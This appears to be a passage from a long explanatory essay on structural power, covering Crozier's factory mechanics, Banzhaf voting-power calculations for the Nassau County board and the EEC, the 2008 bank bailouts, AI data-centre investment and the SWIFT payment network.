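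In a 1990 study, Marlene Burkhardt and Daniel Brass tracked such a shift at a US federal agency. They surveyed employees before a new computer system arrived and repeatedly afterwards. Employees who adopted the system early gained more centrality in the agency's communication network, and more power, than those who adopted it later. Burkhardt and Brass concluded that centrality rose first and power followed, which makes sense if colleagues first turned to the early adopters for help and only later came to regard them as influential.

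However, employees did not become early adopters at random. Those who adopted early may have been more able or more ambitious, and might have gained influence even without the new system. The study is therefore better evidence that a new technology can change who holds the central positions than that anyone placed in those positions would have gained as much influence.

AI tools could cause a similar shift by answering questions that people used to ask their colleagues. For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. Many said they now took such questions first to Claude, the company's AI model. They were describing their own habits and work for the company that makes Claude, so other workplaces may differ.

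*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. People working alone with AI produced product ideas about as good as those of pairs working without it. Without AI, technical staff tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI this difference largely disappeared. Both results suggest that AI makes specialists easier to replace for some tasks. The experiment did not measure whether the specialists lost power.

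It is less clear who might gain. In IFOW's *How AI is reshaping social structures* (2025), the sociologist Canhui Liu expects people who quickly learn to work with AI to benefit disproportionately. That would resemble what happened in the federal agency, but Liu offers no data. The advantage may also not last, because early adopters valued mainly for knowing how to use a tool become easier to replace as others learn to use it.

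### What the mechanics' own aims contributed

The mechanics knew their position was valuable and worked to protect it, so their case is a harder test of whether position confers power independent of goals than the bargaining experiments, where nobody could change the network. An essay in La Vie des idées explains that Crozier saw people in organisations as bound by structures but also as trying to turn those structures to their advantage. He therefore would not have attributed all of the mechanics' power to their position.

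Wanting influence was evidently not enough to get it. The younger and better-trained foremen, like the mechanics, wanted more authority, but they didn't control breakdowns and in most workshops couldn't get it. They were among the most disappointed people in the monopoly. Foremen had somewhat better prospects in the workshops that prepared the raw material, where breakdowns mattered less and production depended partly on the foremen's own decisions.

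Maintenance work does not always lead to the same arrangement. Crozier noted that other factories in France and abroad coped much better with comparable breakdowns, which did not become their central problem, but he did not report how much influence their mechanics had. Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, used the same kind of analysis as Crozier and found that the two plants pursued reliability in quite different ways. Whether repair skills bring power therefore seems to depend on how an organisation arranges the work around them.

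The technical engineer's position gave him power only if he did the job and withstood the pressure that came with it. Crozier came across one engineer who could not stand the constant tension, gave up the struggle with his superiors and neglected his work. The assistant director then dominated him, although the rules had not changed. Engineers had lost the upper hand in three factories. Crozier could observe their subordinates in two of these, and there the engineers seemed to have lost authority over them as well.

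A mechanic who had no interest in influence and simply repaired machines when they broke down would still have had some power over the operators, because they would have had to wait for him. After a bad day's work, they would have had to put in extra effort or lose pay. But he would have had no reason to hide the manual. If an operator had asked how to adjust her machine, he might well have shown her, and she might not have needed him the next time it stopped.

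## The Nassau County board: calculating power from voting rules alone

A voting rule is a cleaner test than the tobacco factories of whether power depends on its holder's aims, because it settles, before anyone has an opinion, who could change a result. In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf used this to argue that three of the six members of the Nassau County board in New York State had no power, even though they could vote.

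The board governed Nassau County, just east of New York City. Its members were the heads of two cities and three towns, and Hempstead, the largest town, had two of the six seats. Members from more populous places had more votes, a system called weighted voting. In the 1960s, the US Supreme Court ruled that every person's vote should count as equally as possible. Weighted voting looked useful because a county could comply by adjusting the votes instead of redrawing its districts. Banzhaf argued against it in his article *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work*.

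### Three members whose votes never mattered

In 1958 the two Hempstead supervisors had 9 votes each, North Hempstead had 7, Oyster Bay had 3, and Glen Cove and Long Beach had 1 each. The total was 30 votes, and Banzhaf assumed a motion needed a simple majority of 16.

Any two of the three largest members can reach the 16 votes needed, since 9 + 9 is 18 and 9 + 7 is 16. One of them with all three smaller members cannot, since 9 + 3 + 1 + 1 is 14. A motion therefore passes if at least two of the three largest members support it, and otherwise fails. Oyster Bay, Glen Cove and Long Beach could have reversed their votes on every motion without changing any result.

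Banzhaf measured power by counting the situations in which a member is pivotal. If a board has $n$ members who each vote yes or no, the members other than $i$ can vote in $2^{n-1}$ ways. If $i$ is pivotal in $s_i$ of these, the measure is:

$$\psi_i = \frac{s_i}{2^{n-1}}$$

For any member of this board, the other five can vote in 32 ways. North Hempstead is pivotal when the two Hempstead supervisors disagree, which happens in 16 of the 32, so North Hempstead scores 1/2. Each Hempstead supervisor also scores 1/2, because the other Hempstead supervisor and North Hempstead disagree equally often. The remaining three members, including Oyster Bay with its 3 votes, score 0. North Hempstead therefore has as much power with 7 votes as each Hempstead supervisor has with 9.

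The British geneticist Lionel Penrose proposed essentially the same measure in 1946, but other researchers forgot about it (Felsenthal and Machover 2004, *Voting Power Measurement*). Penrose started from a member's chance of being on the winning side. If everyone votes at random, this chance is $1/2 + \psi_i/2$, which gives three quarters for North Hempstead and one half for Oyster Bay. So Oyster Bay would get the result it voted for half the time, although its vote made no difference. Brian Barry, who distinguished luck from power, later rediscovered this equation and called the $1/2$ luck and the $\psi_i/2$ decisiveness.

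### Influence or a share of the prize

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had published a different index in 1954. It imagines members joining the supporters of a motion one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose votes first bring the total up to the threshold, and a member's score is the chance of being that person:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}$$

The sum covers every group $S$ of other members that would lose without $i$ and win with $i$. The fraction is the chance that exactly the members of $S$ join before $i$ does.

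The Nassau board's six members can join a coalition in 720 orders. The pivotal member is always the second of the three largest members to join. Each of those three is therefore pivotal in 240 orders and scores 1/3, while the other three members score 0.

Dubey and Shapley's *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index* (1979) distinguishes the two indices by what they count. The Banzhaf index counts the ways a voter can swing the outcome, while the Shapley-Shubik index counts the orders in which voters could come to support a motion. Felsenthal and Machover think the indices also differ in the kind of power they measure. Penrose and Banzhaf measured influence over whether a motion passes. The Shapley-Shubik index, which comes from game theory, measures the share a member can expect of a prize that the winners divide.

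Shapley-Shubik scores always add up to 1, so they cannot show everyone's influence rising or falling together. In a committee of five with one vote each, every member scores 1/5 under both majority rule and unanimity. On Banzhaf's measure, a member scores 6/16 under majority rule, where their vote is decisive if the other four split evenly, and 1/16 under unanimity, where it is decisive if the other four all vote yes. Most county board decisions apply to everyone, including the losers, so Banzhaf's measure suits the board better.

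### Sixteen votes or nineteen

Banzhaf's arithmetic is right, but the threshold he used is doubtful. Gibson (1970), in *Franklin v. Mandeville*, quotes a county charter provision barring any town from casting more than half of the board's total vote, but Hempstead's 18 votes are 60% of 30. Hempstead's population probably entitled it to 24 of 36 votes, and the charter cut these to 18 while the number needed to pass a motion stayed at 19, a majority of 36.

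Three extra votes make a great difference:

| Member | Votes | Pivotal if 16 needed | Pivotal if 19 needed | Shapley-Shubik if 19 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each Hempstead supervisor | 9 | 16 of 32 | 15 of 32 | 30% |
| North Hempstead | 7 | 16 of 32 | 9 of 32 | 18.3% |
| Oyster Bay | 3 | 0 | 9 of 32 | 18.3% |
| Glen Cove | 1 | 0 | 1 of 32 | 1.7% |
| Long Beach | 1 | 0 | 1 of 32 | 1.7% |

With a threshold of 19, the two Hempstead supervisors need a third member, and one of them can win without the other only if both North Hempstead and Oyster Bay join. Oyster Bay goes from having no power to having as much as North Hempstead. Even Glen Cove and Long Beach can each be pivotal, but only when both Hempstead supervisors vote yes and everyone else votes no.

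So the best-known example of powerless voters probably misdescribes the real board, although it correctly analyses a board that needs 16 votes. Felsenthal and Machover found a similar misreading of the rules in research on the United Nations Security Council. Almost all of it treated an abstention by a permanent member as a veto, but an abstention does not block a resolution.

### Luxembourg's one vote

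The European Economic Community's Council of Ministers offers a clearer example. From 1958 to 1972, France, West Germany and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had 2 each, and Luxembourg had 1. A qualified majority on a European Commission proposal required 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could be pivotal only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favor, which was impossible because each had an even number of votes. Each large country was pivotal in 10 of the 32 ways the other five could vote, Belgium and the Netherlands in 6 each, and Luxembourg in none.

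Luxembourg did have power under other rules. It could block any decision that required unanimity. When a decision did not start from a Commission proposal, the 12 votes had to come from at least four countries, so Luxembourg could be the fourth.

Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined the European Economic Community in 1973. Luxembourg now had 2 of the 58 votes, and a measure needed 41 to pass. The four largest countries had 10 votes each, so together they were one vote short, and Luxembourg's support was enough to pass a measure. Luxembourg had gained power under this rule even though its share of the votes had fallen.

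Votes and power usually match more closely in larger bodies. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) examines the US Electoral College, in which each state casts a bloc of votes for president. If every state voted at random, each state's chance of deciding the election would be proportional to its number of electoral votes, to within 10%.

### Whose aims drop out

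Whether a member is pivotal depends on the voting rule and how the others vote, not on how that member votes, so by definition it does not depend on the member's aims. If North Hempstead elected a supervisor with the opposite views, or one who decided every vote by coin toss, the new supervisor would be pivotal in the same 16 patterns.

The other members' aims are harder to remove from the calculation, because they make some voting patterns more likely than others. Banzhaf removed them by giving every pattern the same weight, which is equivalent to assuming that every other member also votes by tossing a coin. This makes the calculation the purest of the tests of goal-independence, because it assigns no goals to anyone, whereas even Bonacich's simulated bargainers behaved as if they wanted more points.

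The calculation also leaves out persuasion. An Oyster Bay supervisor with a useless vote might still have talked the Hempstead supervisors into building a road, and the count of pivotal votes would not include that influence.

### What the courts made of it

New York's highest court adopted Banzhaf's test within two years. In *Iannucci v. Board of Supervisors* (Chief Judge Fuld, 1967), the court reviewed weighted voting plans from two upstate counties and held that a legislator's chance of casting the decisive vote should roughly match the share of the population the legislator represents. A plan that gave 60% of the votes to a member representing 60% of the population would fail this test, because that member would have all the power. The court explicitly excluded legislators' influence over colleagues from the test. It required counties to support such plans with computer analyses, though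 it worried about drawing judges into a "mathematical quagmire".

The court struck down Nassau's old plan on simpler grounds. Gibson objected that Hempstead had 57.12% of the population but only 49.6% of the vote. The ruling helped the largest town, whereas Banzhaf had complained that the small members had too little power.

In 1972 the county wrote Banzhaf's idea into law, defining a supervisor's voting power by the mathematical possibility of casting a decisive vote. Neaher (1984), in *League of Women Voters v. Nassau County Board of Supervisors*, sets out the new votes, of which a motion needed 71:

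| | Votes | Share of population | Share of voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hempstead (two supervisors) | 35 + 35 | 56.2% | 55.6% |
| Oyster Bay | 32 | 23.1% | 20.4% |
| North Hempstead | 23 | 16.5% | 13.0% |
| Long Beach | 3 | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| Glen Cove | 2 | 1.8% | 5.6% |

The court records list Hempstead's share of voting power as 54.6%, but this seems to be a mistake, since its supervisors account for 30 of the 54 pivotal cases, or 55.6%. An ordinary majority of the 130 votes would have been 66, but the threshold was 71, so Hempstead's 70 votes could not carry a motion alone.

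Pittoni (1972) struck this plan down in *Franklin v. Krause*, partly because the representatives of most of the county's people still could not pass anything by themselves. Pittoni also quoted an earlier judge who asked whether a legislator with nine times as many votes would be allowed nine times as many speeches and telephone calls. In *Franklin v. Krause* (1973), the New York Court of Appeals reversed the ruling. By the early 1980s, according to Neaher, 24 of the 57 counties outside New York City used weighted voting.

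Small differences in votes could still produce large differences in power. After the 1980 census, Nassau gave Long Beach 7 votes and Glen Cove 6, with 65 of 108 needed to pass a motion. By the county's calculation, Long Beach had three times as much voting power as Glen Cove.

In a 1989 case about New York City's Board of Estimate, the US Supreme Court declined to use Banzhaf's index, which it considered an unrealistic way to decide whether citizens had an equal voice. By Banzhaf's index, the inequality was 30.8% on matters other than the budget. Spatt (1993) recounts in *Jackson v. Nassau County Bd. of Sup'rs* that the trial court had instead compared the population per representative and arrived at 132.9%.

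Spatt then ruled against Nassau's weighted voting, and in 1996 a legislature with 19 districts replaced the board. Two years after Spatt's ruling, in *Roxbury Taxpayers v. Delaware County Bd. of Sup'rs* (1995), the US District Court for the Northern District of New York rejected the argument that the Supreme Court had outlawed weighted voting altogether. These courts had to decide whether citizens had equal representation. A court can reject the index for that purpose without disputing that some members' votes can never change a result.

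### Members who vote alike

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis argued in 1999 against applying power indices to the European Union. Governments have policy preferences, so some coalitions are much more likely to form than others, and an index that leaves this out can misstate who has influence.

The 1958 board shows how large the error can be. Suppose a motion needs 16 votes, and the two Hempstead supervisors agree with probability $c$. North Hempstead is pivotal only when they disagree, so its chance of being pivotal is $1-c$. If they vote independently and at random, $c$ is 1/2, and so is North Hempstead's chance, as Banzhaf calculated. If they agree nine times out of ten, its chance falls to 10%, even though the threshold and the number of votes each supervisor holds haven't changed. North Hempstead has no say if the two always agree, and decides every motion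 if they always disagree.

The 1972 plan had the same weakness, because the county added up the power of Hempstead's two supervisors as if they voted independently. If they always vote together, they need only one more member to reach the 71 votes required to pass a motion, and no motion can pass without them. Each of the other four members is then pivotal only when Hempstead votes yes and the remaining three vote no. If everyone else votes at random, the probability of this is 1/16 for both Oyster Bay, with 333,342 people and 32 votes, and Glen Cove, with 25,770 people and 2 votes.

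Gelman and colleagues tested the assumption of random voting on real elections. If voters behaved like tossed coins, the typical winning margin, as a percentage, would shrink with the square root of the number of voters, so a state with a hundred times as many voters as another would have a margin about a tenth as large. In presidential elections from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting curve implied that the larger state's margin would be about half as large as the smaller state's. They also found only a weak relationship between electorate size and closeness in US legislative elections and European national elections.

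They attribute this to swings in opinion. A recession or a scandal moves many voters in the same direction, so millions of votes do not cancel out as millions of coin tosses would. To check this, they removed the national swings from the presidential results and reassigned congressional districts to states at random. The margins then shrank almost exactly as the coin-tossing model predicts.

Penrose had assumed random voting and concluded that, in an international assembly, a nation of 400 million people should have only ten times as many votes as one of 4 million. The pattern that Gelman and colleagues found would make the fair ratio about 63 to 1, and they consider simple proportionality, at 100 to 1, basically fair. Their data come from large electorates, not boards of six supervisors. But supervisors from the same town or party presumably have at least as many reasons to vote alike as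 strangers in the same state.

Felsenthal and Machover answer that the index measures the power the rules confer, which they call a priori voting power, and not what happens in actual votes. Banzhaf had also distinguished the power inherent in a rule from actual power. The distinction makes sense for someone drafting a constitution, since alliances may dissolve within a few years while the voting rule remains. Penrose also said that it is hard to predict how a representative will vote.

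This answer justifies ignoring particular alliances, but does not fully justify giving every pattern of votes equal weight. Dennis Leech, another defender of the indices, argues that each voter has the right to vote either way, so every combination should count. Gelman and colleagues reply that a model can apply the same assumptions to every voter without treating all combinations equally. It can allow neighbours to vote alike, for example, and will then produce different numbers. They accept a general rule that ignores the details of particular elections, but think it should fit how people vote on average.

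They are right about a score like North Hempstead's 1/2, which is an average over patterns that may seldom occur. But Oyster Bay's 0 does not depend on how common each pattern is, because if a motion needs 16 votes, Oyster Bay is not pivotal in any of the 32 patterns. Its supervisor's vote could matter only if the threshold or the allocation of votes among members changed.

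## Banks and governments in 2008: influence that needs no lobbying

Investors have no formal vote on government policy, but several theorists have argued that they hold something like a veto, because governments need investment and usually cannot order private firms to provide it. Political scientists call this the structural power of business, in contrast to the power it gets from lobbying and donations. Unlike Strange, they use "structural power" to mean power that comes from a position in the economy, whether or not its holder has any say over the rules.

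### Punishment that nobody plans

In "The Market as Prison" (1982), the American political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that many reforms automatically trigger a punishment in the form of unemployment or a sluggish economy. Farrelly (2007), in *Lindblom on The Market As Prison*, illustrates this by asking why a government shouldn't double the minimum wage overnight. An employer might cancel plans for a new shop because it could lose money at the new wage, rather than as a protest. But if thousands of employers made the same decision, unemployment would rise and voters would blame the government. Officials who foresee this may leave the wage alone without anyone asking them to.

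The sociologist Fred Block had already described the mechanism in more detail in his 1977 essay *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*. Officials of any ideology need a reasonably healthy economy, because a slump cuts tax revenue and turns the public against them. The economy's health depends largely on private investors, who look at wages and market size, but also at whether the country seems stable and whether taxes are likely to rise. Block called the sum of these judgements business confidence.

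In Block's account, speculators expect inflation when a reforming left-wing government takes office, so they sell the currency. If the government presses on, inflation rises, money leaves the country, and foreigners stop lending. The government then imposes controls on prices, imports and currency exchange. These frighten domestic firms, which stop investing. Unemployment rises, and the government either gives up its reforms or falls. Investors may well grumble and conspire, but Block thought conspiracy was unnecessary because each investor's ordinary caution was enough to produce this result.

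His main example, Chile under Salvador Allende, shows this poorly because the United States secretly worked against Allende's government. France is a better example. After François Mitterrand's Socialists won power in 1981 and raised spending, the government had to devalue the franc three times in under two years, and in 1983 it turned to austerity.

Business confidence is also a crude judgement. According to Block, it falls when there is unrest and recovers when someone restores order, however brutally. French business welcomed Louis Bonaparte's coup in 1851 even though it took political rights away from the middle class. Investors may even act against their own wider interests by blocking reforms that would help capitalism in the long run.

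The veto has limits. In a major war, the government controls the flow of capital, and military production keeps the economy going. In a deep depression, investment is already so low that the threat of losing more of it has little effect. Block thought this was why the state had grown mostly in such periods.

### Which taxes deter investors

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested the argument with a formal model and concluded that it is false in a static sense. With the right taxes and transfers, almost any division of consumption between workers and owners is compatible with continued private investment.

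The trick is to tax only the profits that owners don't invest. Suppose an owner has £100 of profit, and can either take it out now or invest it for a year at 10% and then take it out:

| Tax | Taken out now | Taken out after a year | Return on investing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100 | £110 | 10% |
| 40% on all profits | £60 | £63.60 | 6% |
| 40% on uninvested profits | £60 | £66 | 10% |
| 20% on uninvested profits now, 40% next year | £80 | £66 | −17.5% |

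A tax on all profits makes investing less attractive. A steady tax on uninvested profits takes the same share whether the owner withdraws the money now or later, so it leaves the return on investment unchanged. But an owner who expects the rate to double should withdraw the money at once. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore accepted that the state may depend on capital in a dynamic sense, because the expectation of a policy can reduce investment even if the policy would do it no harm once in place.

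The same holds when owners can move their money abroad. *Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski, 1995) argues that capital mobility tightens the limits on taxation only if investors expect taxes to rise. It concludes that mobility does not convincingly explain the cuts in tax rates over the previous fifteen years.

This result weakens Lindblom's argument more than Block's. It shows that governments could redistribute a great deal without losing investment if they could introduce the new tax system without warning. Elected governments rarely can, because parties campaign on their plans and parliaments debate them. In Block's account, business confidence starts to fall as soon as the left wins an election, before any reform has passed.

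There is some evidence that governments respond to investment. Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984 and found that low business investment went with cuts in corporate taxes, especially during economic crises. This doesn't contradict Block's view that collapses like that of the 1930s free governments from investors, because nothing on that scale happened in those two decades. The correlation doesn't show whether officials acted unprompted or because businesses had lobbied them.

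### Two rescues in one week

The bank rescues of October 2008 help show where such power comes from. The British and American governments wanted to put public money into their large banks, including the healthy ones. If only weak banks took the money, taking it would mark a bank as weak, and its lenders might pull out. The governments therefore needed the healthy banks to take part too.

In Britain, HSBC refused government capital. Barclays also stayed out and instead raised up to £7.3 billion, mostly from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi, some of it at 14% a year. That left the government with Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), Lloyds TSB and HBOS, which Lloyds was taking over.

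In Washington, Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson called in the heads of nine large banks on 13 October and asked all of them to accept government capital. All nine signed, though Richard Kovacevich, the chairman of Wells Fargo, first objected that his bank didn't need it. According to Paulson, he replied that Wells Fargo's regulator would declare the bank short of capital the next day if it refused.

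| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First recipients | RBS, Lloyds TSB, HBOS | Nine large banks, weak and healthy |
| Initial amount | £37 billion | $125 billion |
| Yearly dividend on preference shares | 12% | 5%, rising to 9% after five years |
| Further stake | Ordinary shares, including a majority of RBS | Warrants worth 15% of the investment |

Preference shares pay a fixed dividend and usually carry no vote. A warrant gives its holder the right to buy shares later at a price fixed in advance, so the US Treasury stood to gain if the banks recovered. Goldman Sachs, for example, repaid its $10 billion within a year and spent about $1.4 billion more on dividends and buying back its warrants.

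The British terms were stricter, but they applied only to banks in trouble. Britain put £45.5 billion into RBS and had recovered about £35 billion by the time it sold its last shares in 2025. It roughly broke even on Lloyds. The American programme, which grew to about $205 billion across some 700 banks, brought in over $20 billion more than it paid out. These figures do not account for inflation or the risk taxpayers took.

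### Why HSBC could refuse

In "Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States" (2014), the political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke attributed the difference between the two countries' bailouts to how much banks depended on their home market. HSBC earned most of its revenue outside Britain, so angering British regulators put only a limited part of its business at risk. The large American banks depended on the American market for their future income, so even a healthy one could not credibly defy its regulators.

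HSBC's advantage over the British government came from how little it needed Britain, not from a large role in the country's economy, which one might expect to matter most. In Emerson's terms, each depended on the other, but HSBC depended less. In Washington, the government had the advantage.

The weakest banks and the government were extremely dependent on each other. RBS was close to running out of cash on 7 October, according to Alistair Darling, the British finance minister at the time. The bank could hardly refuse the government's terms, but its collapse would have stopped payments for millions of customers, so the government had little choice but to rescue it.

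Wells Fargo and HSBC make a good comparison because both considered themselves healthy and neither wanted the money. But they differed in the price of the capital they were offered as well as in their home markets. Britain's capital, at 12%, was easier to turn down than America's, at 5%. Barclays, which depended on Britain more than HSBC did, also avoided government capital, by paying heavily to raise money elsewhere. So it mattered whether a bank could raise capital elsewhere, as well as whether it could do business elsewhere. Culpepper and Reinke strengthen their case by adding Germany, where the internationally active Deutsche Bank stayed out, and France, where the six largest banks all took part. Four countries is still a small sample, and each had its own laws and its own mix of sick and healthy banks.

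The healthy banks' absence also can't account for most of Britain's losses, which were mainly due to the condition of RBS. If HSBC had taken £10 billion and given the government the same return that Goldman Sachs gave the US Treasury, taxpayers would have gained about £1.4 billion, compared with the roughly £10 billion they lost on RBS.

The US government had power over individual banks, but it did not drive a hard bargain with the industry as a whole. In February 2009 the Congressional Oversight Panel, which monitored the rescue for Congress, estimated that the Treasury had received securities worth about $78 for every $100 it put into large banks under this programme. The economists Pietro Veronesi and Luigi Zingales calculated that the plan raised the value of the banks' debt and shares by about $130 billion, but that shareholders of JPMorgan, one of the stronger banks, lost money. Paulson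 could make a healthy bank join a rescue that mainly helped weaker ones, but going without a rescue was too risky.

Woll (2016) compared rescue schemes across countries and found that differences in lobbying could not explain why the schemes differed. She argues that finance was strongest when it took no collective action. The government has to pay for a rescue if banks can't agree to organise one together. When they do agree, they have to cover part of the cost themselves, as 14 banks did in 1998 when they put about $3.6 billion into the failing hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management.

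HSBC and the inactive banks therefore illustrate two kinds of structural power. HSBC used its position deliberately when it refused a government's request. The banks that Woll describes gained from doing nothing, and would have gained even if their managers had been too confused or frightened to plan.

### Luck or power?

Influence without lobbying is open to the objection that it is only luck. In "Is it better to be powerful or lucky?" (1980), Barry separated luck, the chance of getting what you want without trying, from decisiveness, the amount that trying adds to that chance. Suppose a government will drop a planned bank tax with probability 0.9, whether or not the banks complain. The banks then have luck of 0.9 and decisiveness of zero. A union whose campaign raises the chance of a new law from 0.1 to 0.5 has a decisiveness of 0.4, but it gets its way much less often than the banks.

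Dowding, who extended the idea to "systematic luck", counts actors as having power over others only if they can deliberately change the others' incentives. One of his cases is Gary, Indiana, a steel town that was slow to regulate air pollution. Dowding attributed the delay to the difficulty of organising a large population when everyone would benefit from clean air but could leave the campaigning to others. On this account, U.S. Steel was lucky that its neighbours found it hard to organise.

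Critics have pointed out that the distinction between luck and power can depend on what officials know. If a government drops a planned tax rise because it already expects a company to leave in response, the company is lucky. If the government doesn't know this until the company tells it, the company has exercised power, even though its position and the result are the same in both cases.

Barry came to think that capitalists have power over governments. In *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, Barry (2003) compares them with consumers, who collectively have power over producers. Shoppers who stop buying a brand of soap rarely mean to discipline its maker, but the maker has to respond. Dowding, Barry adds, accepts that voters collectively have power over governments, although theirs is the weakest of the three cases, so it would be arbitrary to grant power to voters and deny it to capitalists.

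Lukes, too, still rejects Dowding's account, because he thinks power can work through inaction and without anyone considering it. Dowding's reply to critics, *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*, continues to link powerlessness to the problems groups have in acting together.

Barry's comparison with consumers seems right for investors as a group. In the bank tax example, the banks' decisiveness is zero only because nothing except complaining counts as trying. If the government would have kept the tax had it expected the banks to go on lending as before, then their lending makes a difference even though their complaints don't. Dowding's point holds better for a single small investor, who could double or halve their investments without any minister noticing. That investor benefits from a power that only the group has. A bank as large as HSBC is different, because its decision alone was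 enough to spoil the government's plan.

Investors don't need political aims to deter a government from raising taxes, but they do need to care about profit. If they all wanted a reform to succeed and were willing to lose money on it, they would keep investing, and officials would not have to fear losing that investment. Investors would still have power over the government, because it would still depend on them for jobs and revenue, but they would push it in a different direction.

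### AI data centres and the dispute over a backstop

In 2025 structural power became an issue again with AI companies, whose data centres had become a large part of American investment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of US output but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. The 92% figure overstates how much the economy needed the boom. Furman thought that without it, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and that growth elsewhere might have made up about half the difference.

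On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could backstop the company's borrowing by promising to cover lenders' losses. After an outcry, Friar said that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. But in October, OpenAI had asked the White House to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and the companies that supply them.

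David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He argued that the country had at least five major companies building advanced models, and that if one failed, others would take its place. But later that month he cited a report that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth, and warned that a reversal would risk a recession.

The two statements are compatible, because an industry may have a strong hold on a government even if each company in it is easily replaced and has little. Sacks's warning is close to what Lindblom and Block would predict, since he cited the need for investment as a reason not to change course. But it is weak evidence that investment influenced the government, because the administration already favoured the industry and AI companies were also lobbying hard, as OpenAI's request for the tax credit shows.

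The comparison with banks is also limited, because people may lose access to their money the day a large bank fails, whereas a failed AI company's data centres remain and another company can buy them. The danger to the government would be greater if the AI company's lenders failed too, so it matters how much of the data-centre construction depends on debt and who holds that debt.

If Culpepper and Reinke are right, AI companies' power should vary from country to country. American companies depend heavily on the United States for customers, capital, electricity and permission to export advanced chips, so the US government has considerable leverage over them. A smaller country trying to attract one of their data centres has much less, because the company can build elsewhere. The country gains leverage once the data centre is running, because the company can't move the building, but by then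 the government may already have promised it cheap electricity and low taxes.

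## The SWIFT payment network: a hub built for convenience and used for coercion

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries payment instructions between banks. More than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries and territories use it, and no other network reaches nearly as many. A bank that loses access to SWIFT therefore has much less choice than HSBC had in 2008, when it could refuse the British government's capital because it earned most of its revenue outside Britain.

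SWIFT carries messages between banks but does not transfer the money. When a customer in Lyon pays a supplier in Osaka, the French bank sends a standard message through SWIFT. The banks then settle the payment by adjusting the balances in accounts they hold with each other or with a third bank.

### Why banks wanted a shared network

Banks used to send payment instructions by telex, a public network of linked teleprinters. Scott and Zachariadis (2014), in *The Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication (SWIFT)*, report that a single cross-border payment often took more than ten telexes. For each telex, a clerk calculated a security code by hand from printed tables, and a clerk at the receiving bank repeated the calculation to check that nobody had altered the message. Telexes had no fixed format, so people also had to read and retype them.

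In 1973, 239 banks from 15 countries founded SWIFT as a cooperative under Belgian law. They based it in Brussels partly because the rivalry between bankers in New York and London ruled out both cities.

First National City Bank of New York (now Citibank) had backed the SWIFT project but was also building its own system, MARTI. It told the banks it worked with to adopt MARTI by 31 March 1975, or it would return their telexes. Many chose SWIFT instead, partly to avoid depending on a competitor's hub. MARTI closed in 1977, the year SWIFT carried its first message.

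### How a hub grows without a plan

Many networks become lopsided because newcomers tend to form ties with whoever already has the most, a process that researchers call preferential attachment. In the simplest version, each newcomer forms one tie and picks node $i$ with probability

$$P_i = \frac{k_i}{\sum_j k_j}$$

where $k_i$ is the number of ties $i$ already has and the sum covers every node in the network. Suppose A has ties to B, C and D, who have no other ties.

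1. A has three of the six tie-ends, so the next newcomer picks A with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6. A is three times as likely to gain a tie as B is.
2. If the newcomer picks A, A has four of the eight tie-ends. The probabilities are now 1/2 for A and 1/8 for everyone else, so A is four times as likely as B.
3. If the next newcomer also picks A, A becomes five times as likely as B.

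A doesn't have to be better than B at anything to take the lead. If a few early choices had gone the other way, B would be ahead. Under this rule, the number of ties an early node has grows on average with the square root of the network's size. If the network grows a hundredfold, an early node ends up with about ten times as many ties, while about two thirds of all nodes have only one.

This rule usually produces several hubs of different sizes. Banks had a stronger reason to converge on one, because a messaging service is worth more to each user when more banks use it. If every newcomer joins the largest network, a lead of one member is enough to attract them all, and the result is a star. According to Swift's *Our story*, 518 institutions belonged when the service opened. Linking every pair directly would have taken 133,903 connections, but each institution needed only one connection to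 SWIFT, which put SWIFT between every pair.

SWIFT's traffic rose from 51,700 messages a day in 1977 to about 20 million in 2013. Alec Nacamuli, who worked on the original study, had predicted a maximum of 300,000. Scott and Zachariadis found that the founders wanted fewer errors and cheaper payments, and had not been thinking about network effects.

Some later decisions did enlarge the network deliberately. In the 1980s the board used surplus income to connect countries whose traffic would not cover the cost. In 1997 the European Commission pressed SWIFT to admit institutions such as the French post office, arguing that a bank without SWIFT was in effect shut out of international transfers. Both decisions were meant to give more institutions access, but they also increased the number that could be harmed by losing it.

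### Watching and cutting off

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), the political scientists Farrell and Newman argued that governments can use such hubs against adversaries in two ways. With the panopticon effect, a government learns about its adversaries from what passes through the hub. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could watch everyone else. With the chokepoint effect, a government cuts adversaries off from the hub, or threatens to.

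A government that closes its own market to a country leaves that country free to trade with everyone else. If it controls a hub, it can also disrupt dealings between two foreign countries. Britain had similar power before the First World War, when it dominated the world's telegraph cables and planned to use them to damage its enemies' economies. Germany responded by trying to develop wireless.

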